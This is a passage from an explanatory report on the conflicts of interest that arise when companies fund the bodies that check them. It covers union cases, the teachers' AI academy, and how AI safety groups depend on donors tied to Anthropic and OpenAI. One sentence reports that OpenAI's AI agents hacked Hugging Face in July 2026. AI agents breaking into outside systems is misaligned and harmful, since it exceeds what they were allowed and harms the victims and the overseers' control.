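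If heated tobacco turns out to save smokers' lives, researchers who refused the foundation's grants may have taken longer to find that out. The health bodies accepted that risk because tobacco companies had misled them for decades. A rule against taking drug companies' money would be harder to justify, because patients often need the drugs those companies make.

### AIDS activists and drug companies

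AIDS activists have worked closely with drug companies while continuing to attack them. Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of the protest movement ACT UP, wanted companies to test new hepatitis C drugs sooner in people who also had HIV. Companies had usually made these patients wait until the drugs were approved for people with hepatitis C alone. Treatment Action Group (2011) says it met with six companies about the problem. The first large trial exclusively for people with both infections opened that year, with 300 participants.

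Most of these activists took some money from the industry. *Money Changes Everything* reports that Treatment Action Group took $10,000 from Burroughs Wellcome, which made the early AIDS drug AZT, and that one ACT UP chapter took $2,000. The Chicago-based Test Positive Aware Network received $350,000, about half its budget. The director of another recipient, Project Inform, said that none of the groups reported to the company and that his own group had criticised its prices.

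The activists had some advantages that the pain groups lacked. Many of them had HIV, so they would suffer if they praised a drug that didn't work. They dealt with several competing companies, so they had less to lose by offending one. Protesters also kept up the pressure from outside, and a company that refused to talk to the negotiators could expect more protests. In 1997 ACT UP members occupied Glaxo Wellcome's investor relations office to demand wider access to its drugs, and police arrested seven people, as Democracy Now!'s *AIDS activists and the pharmaceutical industry* reported the next day.

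Cooperation was also easier because both sides wanted new drugs quickly. They disagreed much more about prices, which makes prices the better test of independence. Fabbri and colleagues credit HIV groups with helping to bring prices down against the manufacturers' wishes. But several groups, including Treatment Action Group, also joined drug companies in a working group that sought public money for AIDS drugs. POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, reported that some observers thought this alliance made the groups reluctant to challenge prices. The dispute continued in 2019, when the communications director of AIDS United resigned over the group's drug-company funding, according to the Washington Blade's *AIDS group official resigns over group’s acceptance of drug company funds* (2019).

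AVAC, which campaigns for HIV prevention, has refused drug-company money since its founding in 1995. It still works with the companies on research and on access to their products, and says the policy is meant to protect the integrity of that work (AVAC, 2020). Like the Environmental Defense Fund in its work with McDonald's, AVAC shows that a group can be useful to companies without being paid by them.

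Companies can still decide which activists they talk to. In 1998 a coalition of AIDS activists asked Glaxo Wellcome for a meeting about early access to an experimental drug. *In the Hot Seat* (Gilden, 1998) describes how the company quickly agreed, then picked the participants itself and flew seven of them to North Carolina at its own expense. It left out ACT UP, whose members had occupied the company's office the year before. A policy like AVAC's would not have got ACT UP into the meeting, because Glaxo controlled the invitations.

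## What happened when employers paid for workers' organisations?

Unions bargain with employers over pay and conditions, so an employer who funds a union is funding the other side in those negotiations. American law mostly forbids such payments, while German law requires employers to pay for elected councils of their own workers.

### The company union

In April 1914 company guards and Colorado National Guard troops attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About twenty people died, eleven of them children. Many of the strikers worked for Colorado Fuel and Iron, which John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s family controlled. Rockefeller would not recognise their union, the United Mine Workers, and hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to design an alternative.

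Under the Rockefeller plan, which started in 1915, miners elected representatives by secret ballot. The representatives sat with managers on committees for safety, health, housing and disputes, and the company paid the costs. Critics called these bodies "company unions" because an employer had created and could change or abolish them.

Ben Selekman and Mary Van Kleeck studied the plan for the Russell Sage Foundation in *Employes' Representation in Coal Mines* (1924) and found that it had improved housing and living conditions. But the representatives had little influence over wages, which largely followed what the United Mine Workers won elsewhere, and they were often reluctant to press complaints against managers who could fire them. Miners went on strike several times while the plan was in force. In 1933, after Congress endorsed collective bargaining, they chose the United Mine Workers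 to represent them.

That endorsement also led many other employers to set up company unions, which covered roughly 2.5 million workers by 1935. The timing suggests employers often wanted to keep independent unions out. Senator Robert Wagner considered company unions one of the greatest obstacles to real bargaining, and his National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act) banned employers from controlling or funding them.

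The ban is now section 8(a)(2) of the Act. An employer may not "dominate or interfere with" the formation or running of a labour organisation, or "contribute financial or other support to it". The Act defines a labour organisation broadly, as any body in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer over matters such as grievances, pay or hours. Employers may still let workers meet with them during paid working time.

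An employer cannot defend the arrangement by showing that it meant well or that the workers supported it. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled against a shipbuilder's employee committee in Newport News, Virginia, although the workers had voted to keep it. The rule therefore concerns circumstances rather than motives, as conflict-of-interest rules do, but it goes further by banning the arrangement.

A ban this broad also stops some useful committees. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer that had set up committees on pay and absenteeism after its workers complained. The company had apparently started them before it knew of any union campaign. The labour economist Bruce Kaufman has argued that some early company unions gave workers a useful voice. Most American workers in private companies now have no union, so their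 alternative to a company-funded committee may be no committee at all.

Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 makes it a crime for an employer to give money or anything else of value to its workers' union or the union's officials, and for them to accept it. It exempts ordinary wages, union dues that workers have agreed to have deducted, and payments to certain jointly run funds for things like pensions and training.

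### Fiat Chrysler and the United Auto Workers

Fiat Chrysler and the United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union for American car workers, jointly ran a centre in Detroit to train the company's workers. Fiat Chrysler paid for the centre, and between 2009 and 2016 its executives used it to pass money and gifts to union officials. The centre gave officials credit cards that they used for personal purchases, and paid off a mortgage of about $262,000 for General Holiefield, the union vice president who dealt with the company.

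Prosecutors said the payments, totalling more than $3.5 million, were meant to win Fiat Chrysler benefits and concessions in negotiating and applying its union contracts. Court filings said executives wanted to keep senior union officials "fat, dumb and happy". Alphons Iacobelli, the company's head of labour relations, and Norwood Jewell, Holiefield's successor, both went to prison. Fiat Chrysler at first described itself as a victim of a few dishonest people, but in 2021 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Taft-Hartley Act and agreed to pay a $30 million fine.

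What the company got for its money is less clear. Iacobelli also took money from the centre for himself and bought a Ferrari, so part of the scheme was theft. General Motors sued Fiat Chrysler, claiming that the bribes had bought cheaper labour and put GM at a disadvantage, but the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether this was true. Members also voted on their contracts. In 2015 about 65% of those voting rejected a deal that Jewell had negotiated with Fiat Chrysler, and he had to return with one that gave newer workers a path to full pay. Such votes give members some protection from a corrupt negotiator, but only if they can tell that a deal is bad.

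The investigation spread to officials who had stolen from the union itself, including two former presidents. To settle with the government, the union accepted six years of oversight by a court-appointed monitor, Neil Barofsky, a former federal prosecutor. The settlement also required members to vote on how to choose leaders. Convention delegates had always elected them, and one faction had won for about seventy years. Members voted for direct elections, and in 2023 they narrowly chose Shawn Fain, an outsider, who led strikes against all three Detroit carmakers that autumn. The monitor has since investigated Fain too, which suggests that the monitor's office did not simply side with the reformers.

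### Germany's works councils

German works councils are evidence that employers' money does not always corrupt workers' organisations. A works council represents the employees of one workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. Workers can elect one at any private workplace with at least five permanent employees. The employer must pay the council's necessary costs, including office space, training, and wages for the time members spend on council work. These payments resemble the compulsory charges some industries pay for their own oversight.

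The Rockefeller plan also had elected representatives and company funding, so the important differences lie elsewhere:

| | Rockefeller plan | German works council |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, by choice | The company, by law |
| Who chooses the representatives? | Workers, by secret ballot | Workers, by secret ballot |
| Who decides its powers? | The company | Parliament |
| Can the employer abolish it? | Yes | No |
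| What protects representatives from dismissal? | The company's promise | A statute that courts enforce |

A German employer can't introduce overtime or software that monitors staff, for example, without its works council's agreement. If the two disagree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair can impose a decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an employer's use of AI has been legally presumed to need an outside expert, whom the employer pays. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

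German works councils can't call strikes, and they generally can't bargain over wages that unions negotiate. Germany therefore has separate organisations for cooperating with employers and for confronting them, and employers do not fund the unions. A council is probably more effective where a strong union supports it.

The councils' effects are hard to measure. Workplaces with councils tend to pay better, but they are also larger, and workers may be more likely to elect a council when something is going wrong. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), by the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer, reviewed the best studies of works councils and of worker representatives on company boards, and found mostly zero or small positive effects on workers and companies. Finland allows a cleaner test because workers' right to representation there depended on the size of their company.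 *Voice at Work* (2021), by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, compared Finnish companies above and below the size threshold. It found at most small improvements in job quality, and its interviews suggested that representation helped managers and workers share information more than it gave workers power.

These results suggest that such bodies neither ruin companies nor greatly strengthen workers. They don't directly measure independence, since a council might have little effect either because the employer has made it compliant or because the law gives it no power over basic wages.

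Volkswagen corrupted Klaus Volkert, the chairman of its works council, which was one of the most powerful in Germany. Council members are supposed to earn what they would have earned in their normal jobs. But from the mid-1990s Volkswagen secretly paid Volkert almost €2 million in special bonuses, and it also paid for council members' luxury trips and prostitutes. The scandal broke in 2005. Peter Hartz, the personnel director who had approved the bonuses, received a suspended sentence and a fine, and Volkert went to prison. Council elections couldn't protect the workers, who kept electing Volkert's council without knowing about the payments.

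Siemens also got around the rules, by secretly giving tens of millions of euros to AUB, an employee association whose candidates ran in works council elections against those of the powerful metalworkers' union, IG Metall. The workers' votes were genuine, but the company had paid for one side's campaign. A court convicted AUB's leader, Wilhelm Schelsky, in 2008. The legal guarantee of a council's budget did not prevent either scandal, because the money went to individuals and candidates outside that budget.

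### Uber's drivers in New York

Uber drivers are usually independent contractors under American law, not employees. The Wagner Act doesn't give contractors a right to bargain, and its ban on company unions doesn't protect them. In 2016, Uber and a branch of the Machinists union used this gap to create the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber helped fund and which would speak for about 35,000 Uber drivers in New York City.

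The guild got regular meetings with Uber's managers, and drivers whom Uber had removed from the app got a way to appeal with the guild's help. In return, the guild agreed that for five years it would not try to unionise the drivers, encourage strikes or campaign for drivers to count as employees, Noam Scheiber and Mike Isaac reported in The New York Times.

Critics, including the rival New York Taxi Workers Alliance, called the guild a company union. Their case is strong, because the guild gave up its main means of pressure and stayed silent on what may have been the most expensive issue Uber faced. The written agreement explicitly limited what the guild could say.

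Supporters replied that drivers had no legal right to a union and needed help immediately. The guild also won some changes that Uber had resisted. It petitioned the city's taxi regulator to make Uber let passengers tip through the app. In April 2017 the regulator said it would propose such a rule, and Uber began adding tips nationwide that summer. The guild also campaigned for minimum pay, and in 2018 New York became the first American city to set it for app drivers. The guild wasn't solely responsible, because the Taxi Workers Alliance had also campaigned for higher pay and organised protests. Uber may also have found the guild's demands easier to accept because a more hostile group was making larger ones.

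The guild's position on employment status continued to matter. In 2021 the Machinists and Uber supported a proposed New York law that would have let app workers bargain without becoming employees. Other labour groups objected that it would lock in a weaker status, and the proposal collapsed. In 2023 Uber agreed to pay $290 million to settle the state attorney general's claims that it had wrongly withheld money from drivers. The Taxi Workers Alliance, which Uber did not fund, had fought those deductions for years.

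### The teachers' AI academy

On 8 July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest American teachers' union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers. The academy would offer teachers free training in AI. According to CBS News (2025), Microsoft was to provide $12.5 million of the $23 million budget and OpenAI $10 million, both over five years, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. OpenAI's share included $2 million in technical resources, according to Fortune (2025).

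The academy differs from the earlier cases because the AI companies don't employ the teachers. They want to sell products to the schools that do, and some union members fear being replaced by those products. Sections 8(a)(2) and 302 were written for employers' dealings with their own workers, so they probably don't apply. Nobody has accused the academy of anything like the bribery at Fiat Chrysler's training centre.

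AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) defended the partnership as "strategic necessity, not blind trust." The union argued that AI was arriving in schools anyway and that the federal government didn't want to hear from teachers, so they had to deal with the companies directly. It also said it was not endorsing any company. Two weeks after the launch, its executive council adopted *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, which promised educators "robust representation" in the academy's governance.

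Some members thought this consultation came too late. In September, two New York chapter leaders complained of "little input" from ordinary members in *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025). On the day they delivered it, union bodies in Los Angeles and San Francisco passed resolutions against accepting the money. The AFT's California affiliate followed in October, calling the funding a "massive conflict of interest" that undermined members trying to keep untested AI tools out of their classrooms (CFT, 2025). It barred its staff and officers from taking money from education technology companies or attending events they sponsored, and asked the AFT to publish the terms of its partnerships.

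The AFT itself hardly depends on the companies. Its income comes mainly from dues, and the academy's budget is $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 for each of the union's 1.875 million members. The academy depends on the companies much more, since Microsoft alone is providing more than half of its announced budget.

The AFT's public positions on AI became tougher after the money arrived. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for bans on AI tools for elementary pupils in schools and on companion chatbots for children under 16. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union's convention voted in July to campaign for this plan, which also included a tax on AI developers. In September Weingarten asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate financial risks from the AI industry's "rapid debt-laden expansion" (AFT, 2026).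 In a column that month, quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, she wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

This is good evidence against the simple charge that the companies bought the union's silence, because a tax on AI developers would directly cost all three funders money. But the evidence doesn't show that the funding had no effect. The union might have gone further without the money, and the revolt by its affiliates gave its leaders another reason to sound tough. The proposed bans also mostly concern children, while the academy trains adults to use the companies' products.

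The union also obtained binding agreements from two of its funders. Microsoft accepted a safety and privacy standard for schools in September 2026, and Anthropic did so in November. The standard bans companion chatbots for students and the sale or advertising use of student data. It also requires annual certification and gives schools audit rights, according to Fortune (2026). Merod (2026) reported in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* that Weingarten hoped OpenAI would sign too. No agreement with OpenAI seems to have been announced.

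The companies may have given up fairly little. Microsoft writes in its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, that the commitments reflect principles it "has long championed". Anthropic had also committed to the principles before it signed, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). But a contract lets a school hold a company to principles it could otherwise quietly drop.

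The contract has significant gaps. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) excludes general-purpose products, even when schools use them, and expires after two years unless both sides renew it. School districts must opt in, although the AFT says that Anthropic's agreement automatically covers those already using Claude for Teachers. The hostile World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) argues that the exclusion leaves out Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams, which schools use every day, and objects that members never voted on the agreement.

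In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026), Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, praised the agreement's privacy protections but said it avoided the main question of whether pupils should use AI products in school at all. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, wants a five-year pause on these products in schools. Golin also worried that politicians would treat the agreement as a reason not to pass laws. Avoiding new laws would be worth a lot to the companies, even if the union had negotiated as hard as it could.

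Enforcement could be the hardest test of the academy's independence. The academy, not the union, is the party to the standard, and it can end a company's participation if the company fails to fix a serious breach. If Microsoft broke the rules, the academy would have to publicly accuse its largest funder. A school district that had adopted the standard could act on its own contract without risking the academy's budget, but it would have to discover the breach and pay for lawyers.

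## Who pays for AI safety work, and how are its people tied to the companies?

Philanthropists pay for most independent AI safety work, whereas AI companies paid for all of the teachers' academy. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving. They also invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders and employees may soon have far more to give away than Moskovitz and Tuna do.

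### Who gives how much?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. It committed $352 million in August alone. These figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, cover technical research, security, and programmes that bring people into the field. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation.

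Other philanthropic funders are much smaller. The amounts below are rough, and most of them come from the funders' own statements and grant lists:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
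| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20–40 million | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Others combined | About $60 million | About $160 million | Various |

If these estimates are right, Coefficient provided about 70% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 55% in 2026. Both shares are imprecise because funders sometimes give through one another, which counts the same money twice. The 2026 share also assumes that Longview keeps up its pace from the first half of the year.

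Published totals for Coefficient conflict, mostly because people count different things. One widely repeated figure, $336 million, comes from a count on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers. According to Longterm Wiki, it covers AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of everything Coefficient gave in that period. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* first uses the figure this way, then mistakenly presents it as Coefficient's giving to all causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving to all causes at more than $8 billion since 2014.

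Even as a total for AI safety, $336 million looks low. Campos and Schiff counted $330 million by 2023, and adding Coefficient's figure for 2024 gives about $500 million. Single-year figures also differ. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million for technical AI safety alone in 2025, less than half of the $351 million. Its public grants database lists about $400 million for that year under the two most relevant funds, but one of them seems to cover other catastrophic risks too.

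This concentration can mean that one donor decides how large a safety group becomes. Redwood Research studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. A year with little revenue can follow a large grant, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, which its savings could cover.

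In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million, more than twelve times Redwood's 2024 spending. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended over $70 million more for the next two years. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Redwood did not depend on OpenAI for its budget, but it would struggle to replace Coefficient's funding.

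Little company or government money seems to reach independent safety groups. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies, while METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, refuses it. Anthropic has promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, but neither commitment funds outside checks on its models. The US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme, run in partnership with Open Philanthropy, was worth $10.9 million, about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

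### Who holds the Anthropic shares?

Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) quotes Moskovitz as saying he invested to promote safety and would put any returns back into philanthropy.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of the New York Times article that reported this. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds any group that evaluates Anthropic. The nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic's shares rise.

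Moskovitz's public statements would not help Anthropic's share price. As the company went public, he said that it and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". The priorities of Tallinn's fund include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could also cost Anthropic's shareholders money. Tallinn has told critics of his investment that AI would have advanced about as fast without it, though he concedes that the criticism has some force. There seems to be no public account of where Tallinn's own shares are now held.

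According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. So, whether or not the ratings are good, an early investor in Anthropic helps pay for public ratings of the company.

Much larger sums belong to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares. When Anthropic floated on the stock market in November 2026, it sold shares at $83 each. In billions of shares and dollars, the pledge was then worth

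$$7 \times 0.24 \times 0.8 \times 83 \approx 112$$

or $112 billion. At the last private price it had been worth nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion. The founders had not promised a larger share of their wealth in the meantime. Nothing binds them to the pledge either, since Anthropic's own filing calls it a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out.

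Anthropic's employees together hold more equity than its founders. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, values their options and other equity at nearly $250 billion at the offer price. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme in which Anthropic adds its own shares to what they give. The company matches pledges from early employees three to one and those from newer employees one to one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw another $53 billion from the company.

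Most of this money has not reached any charity. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Pledged shares can also stay in donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose the recipients later. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. It has not said when the fund will start paying out. Neither the fund nor the pledges set aside a fixed amount for AI safety, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.

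### What would happen if AI shares fell by half?

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic could add to American philanthropy. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives a combined total of roughly $370 billion for the foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees, which leaves about $150 billion for the people at Anthropic. Ransohoff assumed that the donors would spend 10% of their assets each year, or $37 billion.

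If share prices fell by half and donors still spent 10%, their giving would fall by half too. They might also become more cautious and spend a smaller share:

| | Assets | Share spent each year | Giving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff's estimate | $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| Anthropic's shares halve | $295 billion | 10% | $29.5 billion |
| Both companies' shares halve | $185 billion | 10% | $18.5 billion |
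| Both halve and donors become cautious | $185 billion | 5% | $9.25 billion |

Only part of this would go to AI safety. If 5% did, safety groups would receive an extra $1.85 billion a year at Ransohoff's estimate. That is roughly what all the funders in the first table expect to give in 2026, so the field could double in size. If both companies' share prices then halved, the new money would fall to about $925 million a year, and the field would have to cut a quarter of its spending even if its older donors gave as much as before. They might give less, since many of them also made their money in technology.

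In Ransohoff's model, annual giving could also approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent a larger share of their assets. They would have to spend about 13.5% of $740 billion to reach that figure.

Anthropic's part of the estimate is already out of date. The founders' pledge, the employees' pledges with their match, and the Public Benefit Fund were together worth about $248 billion at the offer price in November. The shares fell close to that price within days, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

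The 10% payout is also a guess. An expert in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* called it "not a crazy assumption" but expected outcomes to vary widely. Donor-advised funds pay out about a quarter of their assets each year, according to Fortune (2026), but some empty quickly while others pay out nothing for years, and the founders' wealth may never go into one.

TNW warns that if AI shares crash, the budget for examining AI companies will shrink just as the need for it grows. Whether the need grows depends on the cause of the crash. If a serious accident frightened investors, safety groups would lose money when governments most wanted their advice. If AI turned out to be less capable than investors had hoped, the groups might have less to do.

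The link to share prices also creates a conflict of interest for donors who care only about charity. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, roughly as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Such a donor could worry that a strict law would cost charities billions. An individual safety group has much less at stake in the share price. If it received $10 million a year from Anthropic's shareholders and their giving tracked the share price, a 1% fall would cost it $100,000. The group would have more reason to worry about annoying its donors than about lowering the share price.

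### People who move between funders, safety groups and companies

Holden Karnofsky has worked for both the field's main funder and one of the companies that its grantees evaluate. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He once shared a home with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and is married to Dario's sister Daniela, the company's president. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful AI.

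Karnofsky led development of the version of the policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. It recommends that AI companies have their safety claims reviewed by outside bodies, which must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky himself wrote, according to Transformer, that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares and no money from the company could therefore still rely on donors whose wealth depends on it.

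Karnofsky's jobs and marriage are documented, but the idea that he still influences Coefficient's grants is an inference. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is very critical of these ties, found no evidence of such influence. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has gone further, accusing Coefficient of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Coefficient may disagree with the group's methods, and the lack of a grant doesn't show which explanation is right.

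Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient, also left for Anthropic in 2025. He works on how the company's AI model, Claude, should behave, and has publicly explained why he still accepted shares in the company. He agreed that owning shares could bias him and that refusing them would largely remove that particular bias, but he thought a salary could also make people reluctant to cause trouble. The shares were worth enough to matter for his donations, his family and his freedom to choose later jobs. He said he might give them up later.

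In the same discussion, another Anthropic employee argued that giving up their own shares would hardly change their incentives. Colleagues had pledged far more money to the kinds of charities the employee supports, so the employee would still want the company to do well. The employee also thought friends and colleagues distorted people's judgement much more than shares did. If so, banning safety staff from owning shares would leave most of the problem in place. A critic replied that people can't notice everything that influences their decisions. Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiment also suggests this.

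Several other people have held positions on both sides:

| Person | Role at a funder or safety group | Role at a company or in government |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | Senior grantmaker on AI policy at Open Philanthropy | One of Anthropic's four board members in 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a think tank that took Open Philanthropy grants | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from 2023 |
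| Zach Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Trustee of the same trust in 2025 |
| Jacob Trefethen | Worked at Coefficient | Leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI and disease |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center; advised Open Philanthropy | Worked at OpenAI, later at the US government's AI testing centre |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders with some power over how Anthropic is run. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny. But Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board, and board members have duties to the company even if they own no shares, so he had a conflict of interest whenever his grants concerned groups that might criticise Anthropic.

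Evaluators often recruit from the same circle. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. METR has also hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Transformer discloses in both articles that Coefficient is its main funder.

Coefficient also helps train people who go on to work at AI companies and at the organisations that evaluate them. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and says that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Former participants make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief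 executive, says in his annual letter that his wife joined MATS in December 2025.

Many of these people know one another through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the movement's public pledge to give away at least 10% of their income. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for one of its conferences in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

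Someone who goes to these conferences may hear about a grant from Coefficient, a job at METR and a job at Anthropic in the same weekend. Berger writes that some people Coefficient wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year on a company's safety team, and think that work is about as useful as working at Coefficient. For a reviewer who agrees with them, a frontier AI company is a possible future employer, as law firms were for patent examiners. Coefficient has also started a programme to help people leave AI companies and found safety projects.

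### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Critics were already drawing conclusions about industry influence from such ties in 2023. Politico reported that year that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had just left OpenAI.

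Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write AI laws and called this a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Both companies had links to Open Philanthropy, such as its $30 million grant to OpenAI.

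Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or choose which offices fellows joined. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, and that it valued "ideological diversity". Zwetsloot also argued that Congress needed outside experts because it had so few of its own, and other groups were paying for similar fellows.

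The salaries and placements are documented. The claim that the fellows served AI companies depends on the assumption that licences would help those companies, and the companies disagreed about that. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing, but Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". It is easier to show that Open Philanthropy used the programme to bring more people who worried about catastrophic risks into government. That would be a selection effect even if nobody told the fellows what to write.

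### How the funders defend their position

Many of these ties are public, as their defenders often point out. Karnofsky's marriage is public, and so is the job that Berger's wife has at MATS. But Moskovitz and Tuna have not named the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's public database also omits some grants. Outsiders currently can't follow money from a company's shares to the groups that judge the company, which is what disclosure is most useful for.

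A better defence is that few other funders were willing to pay. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, most philanthropists did not take the subject seriously. The field lost another large source of money in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In an October 2025 post, Coefficient itself asked for more funders, admitted to holding "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and asked others to correct its blind spots.

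More funders have since arrived, but some of them get their money from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, makes safety groups less dependent on Coefficient but makes the field more dependent on OpenAI's value. A group with two donors, one rich from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI, can risk offending either company more easily than a group with only one of those donors, but it might still hesitate to support a law that would hurt both companies.

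Expertise is also scarce. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes in the US and Britain have had trouble keeping staff. If evaluators refused to hire anyone who had worked at an AI company or had friends there, they would lose many of the people who understand the models best. That is a better reason to accept these ties than to ignore them. To move faster, Coefficient now requires only two people to approve a typical grant, including the person who investigated it. It approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. This faster process is valuable if dangerous AI is close, but it leaves fewer people to notice a conflict of interest.

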